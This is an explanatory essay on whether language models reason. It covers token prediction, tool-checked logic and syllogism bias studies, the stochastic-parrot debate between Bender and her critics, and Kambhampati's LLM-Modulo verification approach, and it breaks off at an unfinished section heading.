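# Do language models reason? Pattern generalisation, tool-checked logic and the stochastic-parrot account

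## What language models compute and what checking tools do

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. They write proofs, legal arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. Much of this text has the form of a logical argument, with premises, intermediate steps and a conclusion.

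Researchers disagree about whether language models reason. According to the stochastic-parrot account, named after a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and co-authors, a model recombines word forms by probability, without reference to their meaning. Subbarao Kambhampati considers the output a kind of loose retrieval from training text, dependable only when an outside tool checks it. Others think the patterns a model learns can include rules of inference, and that applying these rules is reasoning.

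### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". The model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the draw picks "all", the new distribution gives "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a longer text works out the same way, with one factor per token (the bar means "given"):

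P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from pretraining. A training program feeds the network running text, mostly from the web, and compares the forecast at each position with the token that follows. The penalty for each forecast is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. If the text went on with "all", the penalty would be −ln 0.44, about 0.82; if it went on with "that", it would be −ln 0.08, about 2.53. The program then makes small changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the penalty. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

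This penalty leaves open how the network arrives at a good forecast. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is the sentence "The square root of 4 is", which continues with "2". A network can lower its penalty here by storing the sentence or by acquiring a procedure for computing square roots. Storage would be enough for a sentence this common, but a procedure would be more useful for the enormous variety of sums on the web. Whether training produces such a procedure is an empirical question, and the description "it only predicts the next token" is true whether or not it does.

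A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and often ignores requests. An early GPT model from OpenAI, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, wrote "The small dog crossed the road." Developers correct this by training the model on instructions paired with good responses, and then on human judgements of which of two responses is better, but the model still produces its output one token at a time.

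### Intermediate text and tool calls

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. For example, when asked how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 each, a model can write 2 × 16 = 32, 2 × 8 = 16, and 32 + 16 = 48. Users first got models to write chains of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt. Reasoning models write them by default because developers have trained them further, mostly with reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

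One reason the extra text might help is that a model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, while some problems need a number of steps that grows with the size of the problem. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that writing out steps gets round this limit, because the model can record a partial result and use it as input to the next pass. They cite a theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the network design behind most current models. In an idealised setting, a transformer that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The theorem shows that some setting of the weights could do this, but not that training finds that setting, or that the steps a given model writes are the ones that produced its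 answer.

A model can also use another program for part of the work. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a tool call as a process in which the model emits a structured request, ordinary software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The developer sends the model the question and a description of a weather tool. The model replies with the name of the tool and the location "Paris". The developer's software looks up the temperature and adds "25" to the conversation as text, and the model then writes that it is 25C in Paris today.

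Arithmetic works the same way. To calculate 4,817 × 362, a model might write a one-line program, which a code interpreter would run, returning 1743754. The model would then write its answer with that result in its context. This answer is also a prediction, so it could differ from the tool's figure, though a competent model will nearly always repeat the figure correctly. Some tools, including code execution, run on Anthropic's servers and usually finish before the developer receives the response. A correct answer in a chat window therefore does not by itself show whether the network or an interpreter did the multiplication.

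### Validity, soundness and truth

Logicians distinguish between validity, soundness and truth, which people conflate in ordinary speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Truth is a property of individual statements rather than arguments.

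The encyclopedia gives the argument that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid, because its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were, but it is unsound because its premises are false. Its conclusion is false too. Another argument is that all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resides there, and therefore he is a pope. Every statement in it was true during his papacy, but it is invalid because the same reasoning would make a gardener who lived at the Vatican a pope.

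Validity in this sense depends only on an argument's form, which is what remains when we replace its content words with letters and keep only words such as "all", "no" and "some". A reader who judges arguments by whether the conclusion sounds right will reject the toaster argument, which is valid, and accept the pope argument, which is invalid.

### Three meanings of "pattern"

Critics and defenders of language models both describe them as learning patterns. The word "pattern" has at least three meanings here, and one syllogism can illustrate them all: all tigers are mammals; no mammals have scales; therefore no tigers have scales.

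A pattern can be a memorised string. The tiger argument appears on a public web page in nearly these words, and a model that has memorised the passage can complete it without using logic. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that two Llama models with 70 billion parameters appear to have memorised most of the text of several books, and a few books entirely. The standard test, also used in *FictionalQA* (2025), is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest word for word. *FictionalQA* distinguishes this from factual memorisation, in which the model reproduces the content of a passage in quite different words, so new phrasing alone does not rule out recall.

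A pattern can also be a surface resemblance. The tiger argument looks like many valid arguments in textbooks, and everybody believes its conclusion. A model that learned to associate such features with the word "valid" would judge this argument correctly but would misjudge one of the same form from the encyclopedia: all spider monkeys are elephants, no elephants are animals, so no spider monkey is an animal.

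Finally, a pattern can be an abstract rule, such as "if all A are B and no B are C, then no A are C." The rule holds whatever the letters stand for. A model that applies it accepts both the argument about tigers and the one about spider monkeys, and would accept the same argument about invented creatures that don't appear in its training text.

On the tigers all three give the same answer, so success there is no evidence for one over another. Researchers have to vary the content and the form separately. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this with 1,280 syllogisms that covered all 64 types in their scheme. Some were valid and some invalid, and in each group some conclusions were true of the real world and some false. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to answer without intermediate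 steps, its accuracy was as follows:

| | Conclusion true in the world | Conclusion false in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98% |

A model whose verdicts depended only on plausibility would score 100% where logic and belief agree and zero where they conflict, while one whose verdicts depended only on form would score equally well in all four cells. The actual result lies between these, which suggests that the verdicts depended on both. With a chain of thought, accuracy rose to 93% on valid arguments with false conclusions and to 87% on invalid arguments with true conclusions. The models in the study had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, while the largest now have trillions, so the bias may differ in size in current flagship systems.

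Researchers now routinely measure this distinction. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a shared competition that used 960 syllogisms, balanced across the same four categories, and marked systems down when believability influenced their verdicts.

### The checking tools

A calculator takes an arithmetic expression and returns a number. A code interpreter runs a program and returns what it prints, or an error message. Each tool replaces a step that the model might get wrong with one that follows fixed rules, but neither evaluates an argument.

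A logic solver takes statements in a formal language and checks whether they can all be true together. To test an argument, a user enters the premises and the denial of the conclusion, because an argument is valid exactly when that combination is impossible. A tutorial hosted by Mintlify gives Z3, a widely used solver, the statements that all humans are mortal, that Socrates is human, and that Socrates is not mortal. Z3 returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable, so the argument is valid. Z3 would return "sat" for the pope argument, because a Vatican resident who is not a pope contradicts neither premise. A solver can also return "unknown" if it cannot determine the answer.

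Someone first has to translate English into the formal language, a step called formalisation, and grammar is a poor guide to logical form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "Tony is a ferocious tiger", which implies that Tony is a tiger, with "Clinton is a lame duck", which doesn't imply that Clinton is a duck. Language models can do this translation themselves. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters was weak at judging syllogisms directly, but became useful when it translated them into formulas and a logic prover checked their validity.

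A proof assistant takes a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and either accepts the proof or returns an error. Unlike with a solver, the user supplies the proof. According to *Theorem Proving in Lean*, a manual for one such system, every inference and every step of a calculation must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms. In Lean, a proof of the toaster argument is a small function: it takes any toaster, applies the first premise to obtain a thing made of gold, and applies the second to obtain a time-travel device. A small program called the kernel checks that these steps fit together. Lean also has automation that helps users find proofs. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel checks whatever the automation produces, so a bug in the automation does not endanger the result. An AI system can also write the proof. In Tau Ceti, a project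 described on the Lean website, AI systems write formal mathematics under human direction and the kernel checks the proofs.

A verifier is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. It is sound if it never accepts an answer that breaks the stated specification. (This sense of "sound" has nothing to do with whether an argument's premises are true.) A sound verifier may still reject good answers, and a program that rejected everything would be sound but useless. The specification may also fail to capture what the user wanted. A second language model that grades the first is also a verifier, but it isn't guaranteed to be sound.

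The guarantee of correctness comes from combining the generator with a checker. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with sound verifiers for planning problems. Any plan the verifiers accepted met the specification, though o1 alone could still produce incorrect plans.

### Two questions about an answer

A sound verifier can establish whether an answer is correct relative to the verifier's specification, but not whether the process that produced the answer was reasoning.

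Nwadike and colleagues base their proposals for testing models on the gap between recalling an answer and working it out. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A person who had never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could hardly work it out, so a correct answer mostly shows recall. Prior exposure also changes what a question tests, because a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to work out the fourth, but after ten thousand it may complete the next one by habit. They conclude that researchers should check whether the intermediate steps are correct and whether the answer depended on them.

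The answer to the second question also depends on how reasoning is defined. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a search in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. A network that judged the tiger syllogism in a single pass, by applying the abstract rule, would probably not qualify, though many people would call that a simple case of reasoning. Whether an output is correct does not depend on the definition. A proof that Lean accepts is valid even if the model copied it from a textbook, and a model that works through a long division but gets one digit wrong has still given a wrong answer.

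## The stochastic-parrot account and the dispute over meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about whether language models had become too big. It discusses the energy used in training, the prejudices in text from the web, and the habit of collecting more of that text than anyone can document. The models it considers, which predate ChatGPT, include GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (also called weights), and the largest, Google's Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion. The parrot comparison appears in the sixth of eight sections, in an explanation of why people mistake a model's output for the words of somebody who means them.

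### What the passage claims

Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of which forms follow which, but "without any reference to meaning". A form is the perceptible side of language, such as a string of letters or sounds, and "stochastic" means governed by chance. The passage makes several claims, and people who repeat the phrase "stochastic parrot" often have only one of them in mind.

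People who talk to each other have things they want to convey, which linguists call communicative intents, and they keep track of what the listener knows and believes. Bender and colleagues think that a language model's text has no such intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included the sharing of thoughts with a listener. In a line-by-line reading of the passage, Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, raises the objection that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners, and answers that the data preserves their wording but not their intent. He finds the claim about the reader's mind hardest to accept, because companies use human ratings to tune their systems to an imagined reader.

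The claim about stitching is about how a model produces text. In a weak sense, it is true of everyone, because anyone who writes English recombines English words. "Haphazardly" suggests a stronger claim, that a model relies only on information about which forms tend to occur together.

Bender and colleagues also argue that readers supply the coherence they find in a language model's text. Their example is a passage from GPT-3 about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company. It gives his year of birth, his commands in Chechnya and Abkhazia, and a seat in the Russian parliament since 2016, and it reads as if somebody had looked him up. They say we understand any text by building a partial picture of its author and asking what that person must have meant. In their view, we do this by habit even when there is no author, and the meaning we find in that case is an illusion.

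They therefore warn that fluency is no evidence of truth. A reader cannot tell from the wording of the Wagner passage whether the seat in parliament is real. They also cite the case of a Palestinian man whose Facebook post said "good morning" in Arabic. Translation software rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. A garbled translation might have led the police to doubt it, but this one was in fluent Hebrew.

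A footnote proposes distinguishing communicative intent from mere control over a model's topic or style by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. This is an odd test if the question is what happens inside a network, because a new liability law could change the result without changing the network's weights. It makes more sense if intent partly means taking responsibility for what one says, as Bender and colleagues seem to understand it.

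### The argument from form

The 2021 paper asserts that models have no access to meaning but does little to prove it. For the proof it refers to an article that Bender wrote with Alexander Koller in 2020, *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding). Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a long attack on the parrot account, quotes the definition in symbols:

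M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pairs that belong together. Bender and Koller stipulate that an intent is about something outside language. When a person says "open the window", the expression is the three words, and the intent concerns an actual window.

Bender separates what a speaker conveys from the conventional meaning that a dictionary and a grammar can provide. In the slides for her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), she illustrates the difference with a conversation. Someone wondering whether to take an umbrella asks a friend if it is raining, and the friend says yes. The first speaker concludes that the friend thinks they should take the umbrella, and the friend replies that they didn't say that. Both know what "yes" means, but they disagree about what the friend conveyed by it.

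The argument is that language models don't learn meaning because they are trained only on expressions. On this view, understanding a language means being able to get from expressions to intents, and a learner that sees only one side of that relation cannot recover the other.

Gyges calls this circular because, if we define meaning as involving something outside language and the training data is all language, the conclusion follows by definition and no experiment could test it. But the definition alone does not yield the conclusion. Bender and Koller must also hold that text, however much of it there is, carries too little evidence for a model to work out what lies outside it. That claim about learning could be wrong. A historian can work out much of the layout of a vanished town from its tax rolls, though the rolls are only text. Bender and Koller could answer that the historian already knows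 what a street is.

Their octopus example is meant to make the claim plausible. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one of the islanders will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It can keep up small talk. When the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can get by with the kind of praise that followed similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't send a useful answer because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

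The octopus is assumed to be clever, so its failure must come from the material it learned from. Bender concludes in her slides that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form.

Gyges replies that language models do answer such questions. Some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. In 2023, an early version of GPT-4, which had supposedly seen no images, explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer placed the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, the laptop on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap. Gyges also thinks the story is persuasive because the octopus overhears so little. A real octopus would hear a few thousand messages, whereas a creature that lived for a million years and read every text message ever sent might understand the language rather well.

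Critics also point to a remark about arithmetic in the 2020 article. Bender and Koller held that no pure language model, meaning one trained only to predict text, could correctly complete the words "Three plus five equals". Today's models can do this and far harder sums without a calculator, using methods that researchers have partly traced inside the network. The remark was mistaken as a forecast of what prediction training could produce.

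How this affects the wider argument depends on what the octopus story was meant to show. A defender can say without contradiction that a model may explain catapults perfectly well and still mean nothing by the word "rope", because the reader supplies the meaning. But in the story, the octopus's useless reply to the bear attack was the sign that meaning was missing. If a system without meaning can send a useful reply, the story no longer shows what the lack of meaning consists in, and the argument has to rest on the definition of meaning alone.

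### Bender's position in 2026

In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender still maintains that language models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only manipulate linguistic form at a fundamental level. She compares them with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist with a few rules, one of which turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" While using it, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that her conversation would be private. Bender thinks today's chatbots affect their users in the same way, though their linguistic information comes from huge amounts of text instead of hand-written rules.

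Developers infer from scores on finite sets of test questions that their models can reason. In a footnote to the article, Bender replies that such claims remain unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its better-than-random answers. Her alternative hypothesis is that the system models the distribution of word forms and outputs likely next words, which the people testing it interpret as "reasoning".

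Her demand for a theory is fair, and it applies to her own hypothesis too. Both sides agree that a model outputs likely next words, and this is true whether the network stores its answers or works them out. Testers who see reasoning in the output may be misreading it, but finding out would require examining how the network produced the words.

She has made the same case in newspapers. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she explained that people reading a language they know well go straight from the form to the meaning, so it is hard for them to notice when a machine has supplied only the form. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she complained that companies deliberately encourage this mistake with first-person pronouns and the moving dots that messaging apps show when a person is typing. In June 2026 she gave an interview about the phrase "stochastic parrot"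 to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to an aggregator's summary, AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she said that the phrase was meant for language models that generate text and was never a label for all AI or an insult.

Bender was blunter in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her as saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She expected little from systems that fetch relevant documents and write an answer from them, because "paper mache of good data is still paper mache".

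The remark is false if "by chance" means that models do no better than guessing. In the syllogism study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, the Qwen model did better than a coin toss even on the group of arguments where it scored lowest.

The remark could also mean that nothing in the process aims at truth, so a correct answer is a kind of luck, like the right time on a stopped clock. This is partly true of a model that has only been pretrained. The penalty in pretraining depends on what came next in the text, so predicting a common falsehood is rewarded as much as predicting an equally common truth. Still, people write "the square root of 4 is 2" because it is 2, and a model that predicts text well will often be right because the people who wrote it knew the facts. The remark fits reasoning models even less well, because part of their training rewards correct answers.

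### Which of the claims evidence can settle

Few people on any side dispute that fluency is no evidence of truth. This is easy to test by collecting fluent answers and counting the false ones.

The claim that readers supply coherence is also testable, and ELIZA is good evidence that they can. It doesn't follow that they always supply all of it. The same habit makes us imagine a mind behind a friend's letter, where there really is one. So the habit explains why people would see meaning in a model's output even if there were none, but we can't use it to determine whether there is any.

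The claim that language models stitch text together haphazardly can be tested if "haphazardly" is an essential part of it. Researchers can give models problems unlike anything in their training text, or look inside the network for something more organised than word associations. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) itself relied on such tests. It cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions, and took the results to show that models were exploiting the clues without understanding the language. Those experiments tested BERT and its contemporaries, which are many generations old, and the same method can produce different results for other models.

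The claim that language models have no "model of the world" can also be investigated. Gyges cites a 2024 study by Huh and co-authors, who compared networks trained on text with networks trained on images. They found that the two kinds organise their internal representations in similar ways, and more so as the networks grow. Roughly, if a vision network treats pictures of cats and dogs as more alike than pictures of cats and lorries, a text network tends to arrange the words similarly. This would be hard to explain if text held nothing but accidents of wording. Gyges concludes that the study falsifies the parrot account altogether, which seems too strong. The similarity shows that a text network has picked up some of the structure of the world. But Bender and Koller were asking whether this makes the network's representation of "cat" about cats, and a critic could accept the whole study and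 still answer no.

The claims about intent and meaning are the hardest to test, and nothing could count against some versions of them. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that even flawless execution of a task we associate with intelligence wouldn't make a system intelligent. They object to calling what models produce "reasoning" or "chain of thought", because using those words assumes a conclusion that ought to be argued for. They quote a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He advised a programmer tempted to call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to call it "G0034" instead, and then see whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

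This is good advice, but it assumes that people can be convinced somehow. If performance can never convince them, the evidence would have to come from inside the system, and Bender and Inie would need to say what we should find there.

In her encyclopedia article, Bender does tie understanding to a task. She discusses a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: the police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence, or because they advocated violence. In the first, "they" most likely means the police, and in the second the protestors. A translator into French has to decide which is meant, because "la police" takes the pronoun "elle" and the protestors take a plural one. Bender says that surface patterns in the text can approximate the right choice, but that making it in the general case requires understanding the text and knowing something about society.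 If a model chose correctly across a large and varied set of new sentences, she would have to grant it some understanding or conclude that the task didn't require understanding after all.

### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead reject Bender and Koller's initial definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that much of meaning comes from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. Understanding "checkmate", for example, means knowing that it ends the game, that the king cannot escape it, and that the player who delivers it wins. On this view, we can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not by looking at its training data or objective.

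Gyges gives examples that fit this view. We learn group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, from other words and not by touch, and very few people learn the concept of habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) by being detained. Gyges also mentions an older tradition in linguistics, associated with J. R. Firth, in which at least part of a word's meaning comes from the words that appear around it, which a text corpus records.

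The natural reply is that a law student learning about habeas corpus already knows what a door, a guard and a body are. She understands the new concept through older ones, some of which she learned through physical contact with things. A model learns how words relate to one another but has no experience connecting any of them to what they refer to. This is a serious difficulty for words like "rope" or "warm", but it is much less clear what such experience would be in pure mathematics.

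For the question of reasoning, the mathematical case matters more than the rope. Validity depends only on form, so the solver Z3 can confirm that the toaster argument is valid without any connection to toasters, and so can a person who doesn't know what a toaster is. A model trained on text could therefore draw valid conclusions from premises even if Bender and Koller are right that it doesn't know what its words refer to. It would be less able to judge whether the premises were true, but that is a different defect from being unable to reason validly from them.

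Bender could resist this by saying that Z3 doesn't reason either, and that the people who set up the problem and read the result do the reasoning. Some philosophers regard reasoning as a practice of giving reasons to others and answering for them, and the footnote on accountability suggests some sympathy for that idea. On that view, a model that never made a logical mistake would still not be reasoning. One can use the word this way, but then "models do not reason" is not a claim about how often their conclusions follow, though most people who hear it will take it as one.

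### Grounding through training

Other critics accept that meaning needs a connection to the world, usually called grounding, and argue that models have one. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish several things called grounding, including a link to the senses and a link to other speakers. They think the one at issue is reference, or whether an internal state is about a particular thing in the world. Drawing on philosophical theories of how mental states come to be about things, they argue that this depends on the state's causal history. If people rate a model's answers partly on whether they are true, and training keeps the internal states that lead to good ratings, then some of those states exist because they tracked the facts, much as a frog has fly-detecting cells because they helped its ancestors catch flies.

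Gyges puts more weight on image input. The major models since GPT-4 have taken in images alongside text, and some take in audio and video, so the premise that their only input is form is out of date. The 2021 paper defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings. Gyges argues that under this definition the paper's argument no longer covers the leading systems, and that broadening the term to include them requires an argument the paper doesn't contain.

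Bender applies the "stochastic parrot" description to current chatbots, still on the grounds that they manipulate form. She could extend the argument to images by saying that a photograph reaches the network as another array of numbers, and that learning which captions go with which arrays is again matching forms to forms. But a retina also delivers signals, so the extended argument would need to explain why light on a retina gives a child access to the world when light on a camera sensor gives a model none. A possible answer from Bender's slides is that children learn language in rich social interaction with people who attend to the same things they do. Models would then be missing interaction with other people rather than sensory input.

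Coelho Mollo and Millière consider images and bodies neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. So people who think that models can mean something disagree about why.

### Whether a tool result counts as grounding

Models now also receive results from calculators, interpreters and proof assistants, and these results don't depend on which words usually follow which. An interpreter would return 1,743,754 for 4,817 × 362 even if every web page gave a different answer.

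Salvaggio considers a similar case, a chatbot that can look up whether a train has left the station. He grants that this makes the chatbot more useful but thinks it changes little about meaning. The state of the train arrives as text, like any other part of the prompt, and the model responds with more text. The thermometer reading in the earlier example also entered the conversation as text, the two characters "25". On this view, the connection between "25" and the air in Paris depends on the thermometer, the developers who set it up and the reader who knows what a warm day feels like, while the model only processes a token.

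Salvaggio's opponents can point out that a woman in London who reads "25" on her phone also relies on a token to learn the temperature in Paris, and nobody doubts that she is talking about Paris when she repeats it. Salvaggio could reply that she has felt warmth before. But that is a fact about her history, and the tool call was the same in both cases. If the model's words about temperature lack reference, they do so because of what the model was before the call, and adding a single number to the prompt won't change that.

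It therefore matters whether the result arrives while somebody is using the model or while developers are training it. During use, the result affects the rest of the conversation but does not change the weights. During training, developers can run the model's program, check whether it passes its tests, and adjust the weights accordingly. Bender and Koller discussed a similar case, allowing that a learner could conceivably acquire meaning if its training text came with grounding data, to the extent that the data represented the communicative intent. One of their examples was a collection of Java programs with unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code does what it should. They called these tests "a weak form of interaction data" and accepted that such a learner has partial grounding.

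Gyges argues that current training supplies this on an enormous scale, through code execution, theorem provers, exam questions and human ratings, and that today's models therefore have access to meaning by the 2020 standard. This is hard to deny for Java, because on most accounts a Java program means what it does when it runs, and the tests show the learner some of that. But the concession covers only the meaning represented in the data. Passing a test on a sorting routine connects "sort" with sorting but doesn't help the model learn what "coconut" means, and a mark for choosing option B in an exam connects a sentence to the world only very weakly.

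Proof checking raises a further difficulty because the verdict connects a proof only with the rules of the system. Given the premises, Lean will accept the proof that all toasters are time-travel devices, and it would do so even in a universe without toasters. If the rules are a kind of language, a model trained on Lean's verdicts has only connected one language with another, which is still form on a strict reading of Bender and Koller. A mathematician who thinks theorems describe real structures would say the model has made contact with the subject matter, because the verdict depends on what follows from what, and nobody can change that by writing differently.

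Piantadosi and Hill's view makes the question less urgent. If meaning lies in conceptual role, then a proof assistant helps by correcting the inferences a model draws, and so the roles themselves, and no outside object is needed. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's approach, the answer would depend on whether training had shaped the model's internal states to track what the checker tracks. They could all agree that the interpreter's figure is correct.

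### Parrots in flocks

Many systems now use several copies of a model that pass work to one another. One copy might plan a program, while others write parts of it and another reviews the result. Salvaggio called these systems "stochastic flocks". His attempt to extend the stochastic-parrot metaphor led to a disagreement with Bender, although he admires the 2021 paper and has often defended it.

In *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio describes an exchange with Bender. An Anthropic executive had shared a diagram of the company's coding system, in which boxes labelled "Claude" regulated other boxes labelled "Claude". Salvaggio posted it as a vindication of his flock metaphor, but added that he was stepping back from the parrot metaphor for such systems because he had found that people often stop listening once they hear the phrase. Bender answered that the hostility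 to the parrot metaphor was not unrelated to misogyny, and that he could stand up to it because it was not aimed at him. Salvaggio agreed about the hostility, and also worried that his version of the metaphor might misrepresent hers.

A week later she read his essay on flocks and objected to its opening claim that AI technology is advancing. She asked which systems he meant and how he was measuring the advance. She also read him as saying that models can do something that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies, and asked what he thought that was. He replied that they generate text, code and images, which are sometimes what people asked for. In his view, the serious criticisms of AI had never depended on its being useless, and chaining models together makes several of the problems worse, because errors compound, waste grows, and it becomes harder to say who is accountable. His one reservation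 about the original passage is the phrase "without any reference to meaning". He says that a model's text plainly has meaning in some of the senses used in media studies, and he tells his own audiences so.

Neither of them took up what seems the most awkward feature of a flock for the parrot account, which is that one model can use another's text without a human reading it. Bender and colleagues attribute the coherence of a model's text to human readers, who habitually imagine a mind behind it. But if one copy of a model writes instructions, another turns them into code, and the code does what the user asked, then the instructions were coherent enough to use even if no person read them. Salvaggio comes near this point when he writes that text can be an illusion of craftsmanship and still function as "operational text". Bender could reply that a thermostat and a boiler also coordinate without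 meaning anything. That would defend her claim about meaning, but she would have to give up the idea that coherence comes only from the reader.

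## The account on which models retrieve and external tools verify

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, worked on automated planning before he studied language models. A planning program receives a description of a situation, a list of permitted actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Another program can check whether the sequence works, so nobody has to judge it by how sensible it sounds. Kambhampati's group has tested language models on such problems since 2022. He concludes that the models produce guesses, often useful ones, and that only a sound verifier outside the model can guarantee that a guess is correct.

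### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that, unlike a database, a language model cannot reliably return exactly what was stored, because it rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. He calls this approximate retrieval. The continuation can mix material from many sources, so it may be new, but it may also be false. In his view, the creativity of language models and their tendency to make things up have the same origin.

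Kambhampati acknowledges that mathematicians rely on pattern finding for their hunches, but he reserves the word "reasoning" for a process that can also establish from first principles that a hunch is right. A correct answer alone doesn't show whether that happened. His example is the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it may have had to think, but a candidate today has probably practised on a list of such questions, and a language model has similarly been trained on much of the web.

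Kambhampati's second argument is about time. A model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. Suppose someone asks it for a yes or no on whether a theorem follows from some axioms in first-order logic. No procedure can settle every such question, and some take far longer than others, yet the model answers them all equally fast. In the position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) infer that such a system cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. This argument is convincing for a model that has to answer at once, but much less so for one that writes out its steps first.

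Kambhampati also suggests why so many people have thought that models could plan. Planning requires knowing the available actions and combining them so that no step spoils another. A model asked for a wedding plan will mention the venue, the caterer and the invitations. This shows knowledge, but nobody carries out the list literally, so nobody finds out whether the steps fit together. In other cases, a person keeps prompting the model until the answer is right. A person who already knows the answer may be steering the model, which Kambhampati compares to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

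### The LLM-Modulo procedure

The position paper proposes a method called LLM-Modulo for using the model's guesses without assuming they are correct. The model may first help the user specify the problem. It then writes a candidate plan, which the system passes to a bank of critics. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible when its turn comes, or whether a trip stays within the budget. Soft critics, which may themselves be language models, judge style and preferences. Many critics can only read a specialised format, so the model also translates its plan for them.

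If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a critic can report only that the plan failed, name one error, or list every error. Some critics can also suggest a repair. A controller combines the reports into a single message and adds it to the model's next prompt. The model then writes another plan, and the cycle repeats until the critics accept one or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

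If the hard critics are sound, they reject every faulty plan, however bad the model is. But the model may never produce an acceptable plan, so whether the system finds a solution depends on the range of plans the model generates. People help write the rules that the critics apply and clarify what the user wants, but they take no part in the cycle of generating and checking plans. This removes the danger of a Clever Hans effect, in which a person unknowingly steers the model to the right answer.

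Kambhampati and colleagues agree that one should use an ordinary planning program instead where possible, since it already finds correct plans and can be orders of magnitude cheaper to run. But a planner accepts only problems written in its formal language. Holiday planning, with its budgets and half-stated preferences, is hard to express this way, but one can write a separate critic for each constraint that is clear enough to check.

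### Two rounds with three blocks

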